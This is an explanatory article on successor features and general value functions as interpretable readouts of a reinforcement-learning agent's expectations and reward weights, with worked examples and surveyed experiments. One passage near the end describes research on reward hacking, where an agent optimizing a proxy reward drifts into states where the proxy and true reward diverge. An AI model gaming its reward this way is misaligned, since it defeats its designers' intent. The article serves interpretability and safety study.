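# Successor features and general value functions as readable accounts of what an agent expects and values

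## Value functions, and what it would take to read one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Many such agents store their prospects in each situation as a single number, an estimate of how much reward lies ahead. Successor features and general value functions are two techniques that replace that number, or surround it, with several predictions of separate quantities, such as coins collected or damage taken. Researchers did not develop either technique to explain agents. General value functions came out of work on robots that build up knowledge of their surroundings, and successor features out of work on carrying learning from one task to the next. But anyone who wants to know what an agent expects, and which of those things count in its decisions, has a reason to look at them, because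 a prediction about coins is something a person can check and a bare total is not. ("Expects" is shorthand throughout for the estimate that the agent's program computes.)

### States, rewards and values

In the standard set-up, the agent is in a state $s$ at each time step and takes an action $a$. The environment returns a new state and a reward $r$, which is a single number. The policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. The goal is a large total reward over time. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

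The action-value function collects all this into one quantity:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

The action-value function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the average discounted total reward an agent receives if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy $\pi$. The state-value function, $V^\pi(s)$, is the same average when the policy also chooses the first action. Both are called value functions.

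*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) uses a toy example of a corridor of three squares, with a reward of 1 for reaching the lower end and 0 everywhere else. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best achievable value of moving down is 1 from the square next to the goal, 0.9 from the middle square and 0.81 from the farthest square. With $\gamma = 0$, only the square next to the goal has any value. With $\gamma = 1$, moving up and moving down from the middle square are both worth 1, because the agent can still reach the goal eventually, so the values no longer indicate which way to go. A value therefore combines the environment's rewards with the designer's choice of how heavily to penalise delay.

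The Bellman equation ties the value of one step to the value of the next:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and the next action. The value now is the coming reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. Temporal-difference learning turns this into a rule for learning from single steps, without waiting for the end of the game:

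$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the corridor agent already has the right value, 1, for moving down from the last square and still has 0 for the square before it. It steps from the earlier square to the last one and receives no reward. The target is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and with $\eta = 0.5$ the estimate for the earlier square moves from 0 to 0.45.

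In that arithmetic, $r$ doesn't have to be reward, and both successor features and general value functions depend on this. It can be any number the agent can measure at each step, and the agent can use the same rule to learn that number's discounted total.

### What one number hides

In a game where each coin is worth 1 and each hit from an enemy is worth −2, an agent stands in a hall with two doors. Under its current policy, it would collect 9 coins and take 3 hits through the left door, or collect 3 coins and take no hits through the right door (as average discounted totals). The left door is worth $9 - 6 = 3$, and the right door is also worth 3. A person who sees only these values cannot tell whether the agent is about to walk into a fight, which may be the very thing they wanted to know.

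Other differences are lost in the same way. A certain reward of 1 has the same value as an even chance of 2 or nothing. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on the next step has about the same value as a reward of 10 that arrives 22 steps later.

Experiments can extract some information from a single value. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) studied an agent trained for 10 billion steps in Crafter, a survival game of gathering, crafting, eating and drinking. The study changed one component of the agent's observation at a time, held the rest fixed, and checked whether the resulting values followed the order that the game's rules would predict. The value of a visible diamond depended on whether the agent had an iron pickaxe, which it needs to collect the diamond. The value of nearby water depended on the agent's drink level.

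This is decent evidence that the value function reflected some of the rules. But the work is slow, and it tests only what somebody thought to check. The comparisons show which of two situations has the higher value, such as having the pickaxe or not having it, but not how much of either value comes from diamonds and how much from staying alive.

*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) draws a distinction that explains why we can't read more from a value function. An agent with a predictive model of its environment can run the model forward and, given enough computing time, answer almost any question about the future. A predictive representation stores answers to only certain questions, which makes it fast but inflexible. An ordinary value function stores just one answer, which is how much reward to expect under a given policy. The obvious remedy is to have the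 agent store more answers.

### Two ways to take the number apart

The first way starts from the reward. Suppose that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of measurable features, $r = \phi^\top w$. In the game with two doors, the features $\phi$ are coins and hits, and the reward weights $w$ are $(1, -2)$. The agent then learns the expected discounted total of each feature under its policy, using the temporal-difference rule above with a feature in the place of reward. Those totals are the successor features, written $\psi$, a name that comes from Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. Multiplying them by the weights gives back the value:

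$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

For the left door $\psi = (9, 3)$ and for the right door $\psi = (3, 0)$. Both doors are still worth 3, but a person can now see that the left door's value comes from 9 coins and 3 hits, and the right door's from 3 coins and no hits. The split also separates what the agent expects to happen from how much each outcome counts. If each hit subtracted 1 instead of 2, only $w$ would change, and the left door would be worth 6.

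General value functions can predict signals other than the task's reward. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) treat a value function as a question about the future and the agent's estimate as its answer. The designer sets the question by choosing the signal to add up (the cumulant), the policy to follow and the rule for when to stop. In one of their examples, a game rewards only a win or a loss, and a cumulant of 1 per move turns the value function into a prediction of how many more moves the game will last. In a race, the stopping point could be the halfway mark or, for the racer's spouse, when the racer comes home for dinner. Murphy suggests cumulants such as whether a loud bang has just occurred or whether a tree is in view.

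Each component of $\psi$ is a general value function whose cumulant is one feature, so successor features are a vector of general value functions that share one policy and one discount factor, together with a set of weights. Murphy starts with a cumulant that marks visits to one state. Repeating this for every state gives the successor representation, and using a cumulant for each feature gives successor features. *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) reaches the same construction from the ordinary value function, by predicting total discounted feature vectors instead of total discounted reward.

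If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, then the successor features, combined with the same weights, give the agent's whole value. A set of general value functions need not add up to that value. They can predict any signal over any span of time, even under a policy the agent never follows, so every prediction may be correct yet unrelated to why the agent chose a particular action.

### Four tests for a readout

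A readout, in what follows, is a quantity taken from inside an agent and presented as a statement about what the agent expects or values. The field has no settled scheme even for classifying its explanations. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers, finds no consensus among earlier surveys, and proposes a sorting of his own by what a method explains (a whole policy, a stretch of behaviour or one action) and how. Sorting methods is in any case a different job from deciding when to believe one. The four tests below are a home-made checklist for that second job:

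- Meaning: can a person say what the component counts?
- Accuracy: does the prediction match what happens?
- Use: does the agent's choice pass through this number?
- Uniqueness: would another equally good training run give the same component?

Each successor feature is formally defined as the expected discounted total of a feature $i$. Whether that definition helps a person understand it depends on the feature. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) points out that a designer may supply the features or the agent may learn them. A person can understand an expected total of coins, but not an expected total of a neural network's seventeenth output, even though both fit the definition.

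The coin total also needs careful reading because it is discounted. Sutton and colleagues explain that discounting by $\gamma$ is equivalent to a constant chance of $1-\gamma$ that everything stops after each step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the 9 coins behind the left door are the average number collected if there is a one-in-ten chance of stopping after every step, not a forecast of how many coins the agent will have at the end of the game.

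Sutton and colleagues also define accuracy. An estimate is accurate to the extent that it matches the true value function for its question. They concede that one can rarely measure this error exactly, so researchers usually run the policy many times from the same state and average the totals instead. Murphy notes that temporal-difference learning converges to the right values, under suitable conditions, when the agent keeps a separate entry for each state, but that it may diverge with neural networks. *ProAct* (2026) reports that agents that run on large language models learn value estimates with high variance on long tasks, and links the precise estimates of older game-playing systems to the huge number of samples that could be collected with small networks.

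Errors in the predicted components can cancel when the components are combined into a value. An agent that predicts 11 coins and 4 hits behind the left door still gets a value of 3, so checking the total does not show that the components are correct. The predictions are also for a single policy, $\pi$, so if the agent behaves differently, even perfect predictions will not match what happens.

The use test is the one a good-looking readout most easily fails. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025), a paper on extracting readable policies, distinguishes value-based agents from actor-critic agents. It explains that a value-based agent takes the action with the highest $Q$, so its choice depends directly on the values. (Strictly, only the differences between them matter. Adding 5 to the value of every action in a state doesn't change what the agent does.) An actor-critic agent has two learned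 parts: an actor that selects actions and a critic that estimates value. The critic's estimates guide the updates to the actor during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the critic "a learned measuring instrument" and adds that the two parts share layers in some implementations and are separate networks in others.

The Crafter agent was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm. The researchers therefore recovered the critic's knowledge about diamonds and pickaxes. That knowledge presumably shaped the actor, but the comparison of values does not show that the actor's choice on a given step depends on it.

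*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses a lightweight probe to estimate value from a language model's own hidden states. In a mathematics setting, this method trained the model to a higher score than PPO with a separate critic as large as the model. The hidden states therefore contain value information good enough to train with. Finding it in the same network that chooses the words brings us closer to knowing what drives those choices, but a probe alone cannot show whether the information influences the next word the model produces.

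*From Memories to Maps* (2025) tested whether value could be decoded from the internal representations of a transformer agent at the moment of decision. The agent learns new tasks from the experience in its input. Decoding worked best at a discount factor of 0.4, where value fades beyond about two steps from the reward, too short a range to guide the agent. The researchers concluded that the agent's strategy may rest more on a learned spatial layout than on values. Changing the value estimate inside the agent and checking whether its action changes would give more direct evidence of whether the agent uses it.

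Uniqueness looks safe at first. Once the reward, the policy and the discount factor are fixed, the true value function is fixed too, and Murphy notes that even where a task has several optimal policies they all share one value function. (The proviso about the reward matters. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward at each step. In the discounted sum all the terms cancel except the first, so every action's value in state $s$ shifts by $-\Phi(s)$ and the ranking of actions stays put. Two agents can behave identically and hold quite different values.)

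Successor features can differ between optimal agents even when their values are the same. Suppose the two doors are the best options in the game. One training run settles on the left door and another on the right. Both agents are optimal, and both give the hall a value of 3, but the hall's successor features are $(9, 3)$ in the first agent and $(3, 0)$ in the second. Each readout is a clear and accurate description of one agent's behavior, but it is not a fact about the task, and another training run may not reproduce it.

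Learned features are much less constrained. Barreto and colleagues observe that their reward formula can represent any reward, because one of the features may be the reward. An agent that learned such a feature would give it a weight of 1, and that feature's successor feature would be the ordinary value function.

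## Successor features: expected feature totals multiplied by reward weights

The oldest set of features has one indicator for each state, so the designer doesn't choose the features and can't include the reward itself as one. In *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, Dayan (1993) argued that a learner should treat two states as alike to the extent that similar states follow them, and used a navigation task to show that temporal-difference learning can produce such a representation.

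This successor representation is a table. Its entry for a pair of states $s$ and $j$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $j$ by an agent that starts in $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$. Multiplying each entry by the reward $R(j)$ found in that state, and adding up, gives the value of $s$:

$$M^\pi(s,j) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = j\} \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_j M^\pi(s,j)\,R(j)$$

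In the three-square corridor, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a policy that always moves down, the row for the farthest square is $(1,\ 0.9,\ 0.81)$, because the agent starts there, reaches the middle square after one step and reaches the square next to the goal after two. The reward of 1 comes with the move out of that last square, so $R = (0, 0, 1)$ and the value is 0.81, as before. If the designer moves the reward to the middle square, $R$ becomes $(0, 1, 0)$ and the value becomes 0.9, without the agent having to learn anything new about how it moves.

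The table satisfies a Bellman equation. The expected number of discounted visits to a state, starting from $s$, is one if $s$ is that state and zero otherwise, plus the discounted visits expected from the next state. The learning rule is therefore the same as for values, except that the agent predicts a vector marking which state it is in instead of a reward, as *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (2023) points out.

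A game with a million states would need a table with a trillion entries, which is too many for a person to read. Successor features make the table smaller by counting a few quantities instead of visits to every state.

### The derivation

Barreto and colleagues derive the value formula by putting their weighted sum for the reward, $r_{t+1} = \phi_{t+1}^\top w$, into the definition of the action-value function:

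$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\,\phi_{t+1}^\top w + \gamma\,\phi_{t+2}^\top w + \gamma^2\phi_{t+3}^\top w + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

The weights $w$ are the same at every step and in every possible future, so they can come out of the sum and out of the average:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\,\phi_{t+1} + \gamma\,\phi_{t+2} + \gamma^2\phi_{t+3} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]^\top w = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

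The proof involves no approximation and holds for any policy $\pi$, but it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. If that sum misses the true reward by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step, the value can be off by up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.9$.

If every possible transition has its own feature, $w$ is the list of all rewards, and the formula is Dayan's with transitions in place of states. Barreto and colleagues add that most of this list is unnecessary, since a transition that never carries a reward needs no feature.

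The learning target for $\psi$ comes from its Bellman equation:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi^\pi(s', \pi(s'))\,\right]$$

Suppose the features are coins and hazards, and the agent's current estimate for some action is $(2, 1)$. It takes the action, picks up one coin and meets no hazard, so $\phi = (1, 0)$. It lands in a state where its estimate is also $(2, 1)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is $(1 + 1.8,\ 0 + 0.9) = (2.8,\ 0.9)$, and a learning rate of 0.5 moves the estimate to $(2.4,\ 0.95)$. Compared with the target, the original estimate was 0.8 too low for coins and 0.1 too high for hazards. An ordinary value learner with weights of 1 and −1 would have computed a single error of 0.9 for the same step, which doesn't show how much each feature contributed.

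That update does not use the reward weights. The agent either receives them with the task or fits them separately by regressing observed rewards on features.

### Coins and hazards

An agent stands at a junction. Under its policy $\pi$, going left has successor features $(3, 1)$, which are the expected discounted totals of coins and hazards, and going right has $(2, 0.5)$. The table gives the values of both actions under two sets of reward weights.

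| Reward weights $w$ | Value of left | Value of right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, -1)$ | $3 - 1 = 2$ | $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ | $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$ |
| $(1, -3)$ | $3 - 3 = 0$ | $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$ | $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ |

The agent prefers left when the penalty per hazard is 1 and right when it is 3. The expected coins and hazards are the same in both rows, so the change in preference comes entirely from $w$.

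Each term in the sums is a product $w_i\psi_i$, the contribution of one feature to the value of one action. To explain a choice, though, one has to compare two actions:

$$Q^\pi(s,\text{left}) - Q^\pi(s,\text{right}) = \sum_i w_i\left[\psi_i^\pi(s,\text{left}) - \psi_i^\pi(s,\text{right})\right]$$

Going left brings, on average, one more coin and half a hazard more than the other action. If each coin is worth 1, a person can work out from these differences that the two actions tie when the penalty per hazard is exactly 2. Going left is better at a penalty of 1 and worse at a penalty of 3.

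The products can mislead when read on their own. If the road that both branches lead to held 20 more coins, again as a discounted total, the coin terms would become 23 and 22, far larger than any hazard term. The choice would stay the same, because the 20 coins cancel in the difference between the branches. An explanation based on the largest product would wrongly attribute the decision to the coins, when the hazard penalty of 3 determined it.

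Large weights also magnify errors in the predicted feature totals. Suppose the true hazard total on the left is 0.8 and the agent estimates 1. With a penalty of 1 per hazard, the agent still correctly chooses left. With a penalty of 3, the true value of left is 0.6 and the value of right is 0.5, but the agent turns right because it overestimated the hazard total by 0.2.

### What has to be learned again

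If the policy and the environment stay the same, a change in reward changes only $w$. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a producer with a stable production line whose goods sell at different prices from month to month. The producer can keep the output forecast and update only the prices. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) applies this property to an inventory system with a fixed restocking rule, where one can change the weights after collecting the data without running the system again. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) describes a successor-feature model as a way to evaluate a policy under any weights without new trials, provided the dynamics are fixed.

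The dynamics are the rules by which actions lead to new states. If they change, for example because a corridor floods or the floor gets slippery, the old $\psi$ no longer gives the right expected feature totals, but $w$ is still correct. A change of policy also changes $\psi$ but not $w$.

These cases are linked, because an agent that learns of a new reward usually has reason to change its policy, and $\psi$ goes out of date when it does. How much this matters depends on how different the new behavior is, and the early experiments give some idea of how much the effect varies.

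### The 2017 transfer experiments

In the 2017 version of their paper, Barreto and colleagues tested successor features on two kinds of problem. The first was navigation through four rooms containing twelve objects of three classes. The agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones on the way. Reaching the goal always earned 1. The reward for each class of object was a random number between −1 and 1 that changed every 20,000 steps. Each change began a new task, and there were 250 tasks in all.

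The successor-feature agent kept the $\psi$ it had learned on every earlier task. On a new task, it multiplied each stored $\psi$ by the new reward weights and took the action with the highest value under any stored policy. This is called generalized policy improvement. The two baselines were Q-learning, which learns action values directly and started afresh on each task, and probabilistic policy reuse, which also drew on old policies but had no successor features. Over 30 runs, the average return of policy reuse was around twice that of Q-learning, and that of successor features was more than twice that of policy reuse.

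Some of the successor-feature agents received hand-made features, one for each object class and one for the goal. Others learned their features from the first 20 tasks and reached good performance sooner. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the learned features gave a denser learning signal because they were active almost everywhere. However, such features are harder for a reader to interpret than one that is active only when the agent touches a coin.

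In another run, the agent did not compare stored policies and carried a single $\psi$ from task to task. It outperformed policy reuse at first, but the two eventually performed equally well. Most of the lasting advantage therefore came from choosing among many policies, and less of it from splitting value into $\psi$ and $w$.

Barreto and colleagues also scattered 15 extra objects of six new classes that never gave any reward. Performance fell gradually. The agent made predictions about these six classes, but their reward weights were near zero, so the predictions should have had almost no effect on what it did. To someone reading the agent, the presence of these predictions in $\psi$ shows only that somebody included the classes among the features.

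The second problem was to move the tip of a simulated two-joint arm to a target. The agents trained on four of 12 target positions, for 200,000 steps each. The features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, and $w$ selected the one for the current target. The baseline was DQN, Q-learning with a neural network, which received the target's coordinates as input. The published results are learning curves, which show that the successor-feature agent soon came close to the best level on each training target. It also improved on the other targets, including the eight it never trained on.

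The choice of features helps explain that last result. The distances to the eight test targets were included from the start, so the agent learned to predict them while it practiced on the other four targets. It could do this without having a policy made for the test targets.

Both experiments scored agents by the reward they earned, which is only a weak check on the separate components of $\psi$.

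### One policy at a time

*Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert, Tellex and Littman, 2017) tests an agent that keeps a single $\psi$ and does not compare stored policies. The agent had to cross a 10 by 10 grid from one corner to the opposite one, which takes at least 18 moves, and the goal moved to another corner every 100 episodes. The successor-feature agent averaged 34.50 steps, compared with 99.46 for a comparable method that learned values directly.

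In that run, the agent went back to random exploration each time the goal moved. In another, the agent moved randomly a constant 30% of the time, and the goal moved every 400 episodes. It learned the first task but failed the next ones, reaching the limit of 200 steps per episode. When a later task had a reward similar to the first, the agent solved it easily.

A likely reason is that an agent trained to reach one corner has a $\psi$ with almost no expected visits to the others. When all the reward weight is on another corner, every action looks almost worthless. Low feature totals can mislead a human reader too, since a hazard total near zero may mean that the hazard is out of reach, or only that the current policy never goes near it.

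Lehnert and colleagues trace the difficulty to the definition of successor features, using two tiny environments that differ only in the rewards of two transitions. This difference changes which action is best in the second state. The successor features of the first state change too, because they include the features expected at later steps.

A change in the agent's later behavior can also undo the reversal at the junction. Suppose the left branch leads to a second fork, where the current policy takes the short route past the hazards. An agent that has adapted to a penalty of 3 per hazard would take the long route instead, and its totals for left might be $(2.5,\ 0.2)$. Left is then worth $2.5 - 0.6 = 1.9$, well above the 0.5 for right (if adapting gains nothing there). The table above is correct for an agent that keeps its current policy, but it is unreliable for one that will change its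 later choices.

Even an agent that just picks the action with the highest listed value in every state no longer follows $\pi$. If the predictions are exact, a classical result guarantees that its total reward will be at least as high as $\pi$'s. So at the higher hazard penalty, it will get at least the 0.5 predicted for going right. But the guarantee doesn't cover the individual feature totals, so the agent could reach 0.5 with 5 coins and 1.5 hazards, three times the number of hazards in the readout.

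Training adds a smaller gap between forecast and behavior. The four-room agents explored by making a random move 15% of the time, but their targets for $\psi$ used the highest-valued action as the next action. An observer who counted collisions during training would therefore be comparing the forecast with an agent that moved more randomly than the one it describes.

Lehnert and colleagues concluded that successor features are unsuitable for transfer between tasks with different best policies. This seems too harsh on the method of Barreto and colleagues, whose four-room agent kept a separate $\psi$ for each earlier task and performed well across 250 tasks, but it is still a valid warning about reading any single $\psi$. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the more careful claim that successor features make it fast to evaluate a fixed policy under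 new rewards but do not directly produce the best policy for an arbitrary new reward.

### Making the policy an input

If $\psi$ holds for one policy only, the obvious repair is to tell the network which policy is meant. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, did this by giving the network a third input, $z$, that encodes a policy. For the code they used reward weights, so that $z$ stands for the policy that would be best if the weights were $z$. The value then has two separate settings:

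$$Q(s,a,w,z) = \psi(s,a,z)^\top w$$

At the junction, one could set $z = (1, -3)$ to forecast what a cautious agent would run into, then set $w = (1, -1)$ to calculate what that future is worth to someone who minds hazards less. Carvalho and colleagues list dependence on a single policy as the first difficulty in learning successor features, and conditioning on $z$ as a way to ease it. This also lets a reader compare forecasts for several policies and know which policy each $\psi$ belongs to.

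To train the network, the agent samples codes $z$ near the current task's weights and applies the temporal-difference rule to each. The target uses the next action with the highest estimated value under $z$, even if the agent took a different one. The same experience therefore trains the network on many policies, including some the agent has never followed.

Borsa and colleagues illustrate the gain with a traveler in a new city. She can go straight to the best coffee place or the best restaurant, or first spend effort looking around, which also lets her reach places that are decent at both. An agent with only two stored policies, one for coffee alone and one for food alone, never looks around, because neither policy would use the extra places and both forecasts therefore include the effort but no benefit. A network trained on the same two tasks, but with policy codes sampled from the whole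 range of tastes, came close to the best possible result on 50 mixed tastes.

A larger test used a three-dimensional room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons. The agents trained on four tasks, each of which rewarded one type of object, and were then tested on new combinations of these rewards without further learning. Some combinations included negative weights, which were absent from the training tasks. All the agents performed fairly well, but those with successor features did better than those with ordinary value networks that took the task as an input.

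Setting $z = w$ to use the new task's own policy worked less well than comparing the four training policies. When Borsa and colleagues drew the training codes from a wider range, the gap almost closed. A reader faces the same trade-off as the agent, because the forecast for a training code is likely to be accurate but may concern the wrong policy, while the forecast for a new code concerns the right policy but is an extrapolation. The output doesn't show which forecasts are extrapolations.

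*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still defines universal successor features this way, but the construction doesn't help when the dynamics change. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on a 3-by-4 grid where the agent sometimes slips sideways. The agent's moves went as intended 65% of the time in half the training environments and 95% of the time in the other half. They then tested the network across the whole range, supplying the true reward weights. Its values were most accurate when moves went as intended slightly under 80% of the time, which is about the average of the two training conditions but was never a condition it trained on.

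The remedy adds weights for the dynamics to those for the reward. On this small grid, the average error in value fell from 0.131 to 0.063, and the share of states in which the agent chose the best action rose from 86.7% to 93.6%. A variant trained with a single step cost had the worst value error, 0.263, yet chose the best action in 91.3% of states, which suggests that good behavior is poor evidence of accurate value estimates.

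### Likely, frequent or soon

Even an exact $\psi$ for the right policy mixes chance with delay, as any discounted total does. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the 0.5 hazards on the right-hand branch could mean an even chance of a hit on the next step, a certain hit on about the seventh or eighth step ($0.9^6 \approx 0.53$ and $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$), or a 5% chance of a hit on every step forever ($0.05/(1 - 0.9) = 0.5$). Someone deciding whether to stop the agent would want to know which of these to expect.

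One alternative counts only the first visit. *A First-occupancy Representation For Reinforcement Learning* argues that adding up all visits is the wrong summary when the agent can collect a reward only once or wants to arrive as fast as possible. Counting only the first hit leaves the first two cases at about 0.5 and lowers the third to about 0.34, so constant danger and a single hit now have different values. Each value still combines how likely a hit is with how soon it comes.

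Another option keeps the size of each event. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a function $\xi$ that stores, for every possible value of the features, the discounted sum of the probabilities of seeing that value:

$$\xi^\pi(s,a,\phi) = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, P(\phi_{t+k} = \phi \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi)$$

A one-in-four chance of two hits at once and an even chance of one hit both give an expected total of 0.5 on the next step. $\xi$ keeps them distinct, with 0.25 stored under "two hits" in the first case and 0.5 under "one hit" in the second. It also allows rewards that are not weighted sums of the features, so a designer can penalize a double hit ten times as heavily as a single one. However, $\xi$ requires a longer list of predictions, one for each value the features can take. Like successor features, it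 adds up over time steps, so it doesn't show when a hit will happen.

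## Reading an agent's task from its reward weights

At the junction with coins and hazards, the agent went left or right depending on its reward weights $w$. Someone who finds $w = (1, -3)$ stored in an agent could take it to mean three different things:

- The designers pay the agent 1 per coin and charge it 3 per hazard.
- The agent has estimated those rates from the rewards it received.
- The agent's behavior gives up as many as three coins to avoid one hazard.

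These claims can all be true at once, but each can be true without the others. Which ones a reader is justified in believing depends on how the numbers were produced.

### Weights set by a designer

In the simplest case, a designer writes $w$ down. Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, use a grid with two types of items. The features record whether the agent has just picked up an item of each type, and $w$ is a "preference" vector over the types. If the weights are equal and opposite, the agent should collect one type and avoid the other. These weights state the reward correctly by definition, but they describe the agent only if training worked.

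The best policy depends only on the proportions between the reward weights. Multiplying every weight by 10 doesn't change which policy is best, so Alver and Precup consider only weight vectors of length 1.

Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*, apply hand-set weights to people. They estimated successor features for all 22 players on the pitch from tracking data on 95 matches in Japan's top league. For an attacker, the three features are:

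- the value of a shot, at the moment he takes it
- the threat from the opponents if the possession ends without a shot, outside the attacking third of the pitch
- a 1 for every time step with the ball in the attacking third

The weights are 1, −0.5 and 0.2. Ide and colleagues chose them by hand to reflect the relative importance of the features, rather than estimating them from data.

An analyst can change these weights afterwards. In one match situation, Ide and colleagues raised the third weight from 0.2 to 1, and a player's highest-valued move changed from backward and right to forward and right. They call this a sensitivity analysis because the successor features still describe how the players in the recorded matches went on to play. The weights express the analyst's priorities, which the players may not share.

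### What the size of a weight hides

In the football example, a few seconds with the ball in the attacking third add more to an attacker's value than a shot does, even though a shot's weight is five times as large. A shot counts once, and its feature is an estimated chance of scoring, so it adds at most 1. The ball being in the attacking third counts at every time step. The data have 10 time steps per second and the discount factor is 1, so three seconds there add $30 \times 0.2 = 6$.

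The sign of a weight also depends on how the feature is defined. Ide and colleagues use the same three weights for attackers and defenders but reverse the sign of the second feature for defenders, so its weight of −0.5 penalizes attackers and rewards defenders.

The next table shows the left branch of the junction again, with a penalty of 3 per hazard. It lists the hazards twice, in different units, and adds a pool of lava that the agent never goes near under its policy.

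| Feature | Weight $w_i$ | Expected total $\psi_i$ | Contribution $w_i\psi_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Hazards, in hits | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| The same hazards, in damage points (30 per hit) | −0.1 | 30 | −3 |
| Lava, in steps | −100 | 0 | 0 |

From the weights alone, a reader would conclude that hazards matter three times as much as coins, or a tenth as much, depending on the unit. The hazard feature's contribution, $w_i\psi_i$, is −3 either way, because the change of unit cancels in the product. Rescaling is the simplest of many changes to the features that leave every value unchanged. The products are all in units of reward, so a reader can compare them directly. This usually makes $w_i\psi_i$ a better summary than the weight of what a feature adds to the agent's expected return.

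Lava has by far the largest weight but contributes nothing. The product can hide the weight's influence, since the agent may be avoiding the lava because of the −100. That influence is visible in the values of the actions the agent rejects. At the edge of the pool, stepping in has an expected lava total of at least 1, so lava contributes −100 or worse to that action's value.

An agent's behavior may still not show how large a penalty was. Alver and Precup train one policy for each item type, with a positive weight on that type and negative weights on all the others. Their method does not depend on the exact values. Each resulting policy picks up none of the other items, so its successor features for those items are exactly zero, whether the designer set the negative weights to −0.1 or −100.

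### Weights fitted to observed rewards

An agent that doesn't know the weights can estimate them. It records the features and the reward at each step, then picks the weights with the smallest total squared error:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \sum_t \left(r_t - \phi_t^\top w\right)^2$$

The result is the agent's inference about its reward. It can go wrong even when every feature has a clear name. Suppose a bell rings whenever the agent picks up a coin, and the agent has seen three kinds of step:

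| Coins | Bells | Hazards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The hazard weight has to be −3. For coins and bells, the data determine only that the two weights add up to 1, so the vectors $(1, 0, -3)$, $(0, 1, -3)$ and $(5, -4, -3)$ all fit perfectly. A common way to choose among them is to take the shortest vector that fits, here $(0.5, 0.5, -3)$. A reader would then conclude that the designers assign half the reward to the coin and half to the bell.

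The difference matters once the agent meets a coin with no bell. The four vectors predict rewards of 1, 0, 5 and 0.5 for it. One silent coin is enough to determine the weights if rewards are exact, but it may not be if they are noisy. Suppose coins with a bell give an average reward of 1, and the only silent coin gives 1.3. Regression then assigns a weight of 1.3 to coins and −0.3 to bells, so the agent appears to dislike bells.

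When coins and bells always come together, they have the same expected total, so the weights split one contribution between them arbitrarily. Each product of weight and expected total is therefore arbitrary too, but the sum of the two products is reliable, so a careful readout would list the pair as one item.

Alver and Precup's theory rules out this happening everywhere by assuming that the features are independent. Features are independent if, from any starting point, there is a route that collects everything of one type and nothing of the others. Such routes can produce data that separate the features, but only if the agent takes them.

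Past data can also mislead about places the agent hasn't visited. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a definition under which a proxy reward correlates with the true reward over the places a reference policy visits, but can differ from it by any amount elsewhere. An agent that optimizes the proxy hard may end up in those other places. One version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and computes the worst such reward that still has the required correlation. These weights are readable, but they show where a policy is vulnerable, not what anyone rewarded or what the agent is pursuing.

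### Weights inferred from behavior

Sometimes the only evidence is what an agent does. Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, infer weights for agents whose rewards nobody recorded, such as other drivers on a road. They assume that each observed agent $k$ favors actions with higher values but doesn't always take the best one:

$$\pi^k(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\psi^k(s,a)^\top w^k\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\psi^k(s,a')^\top w^k\right)}$$

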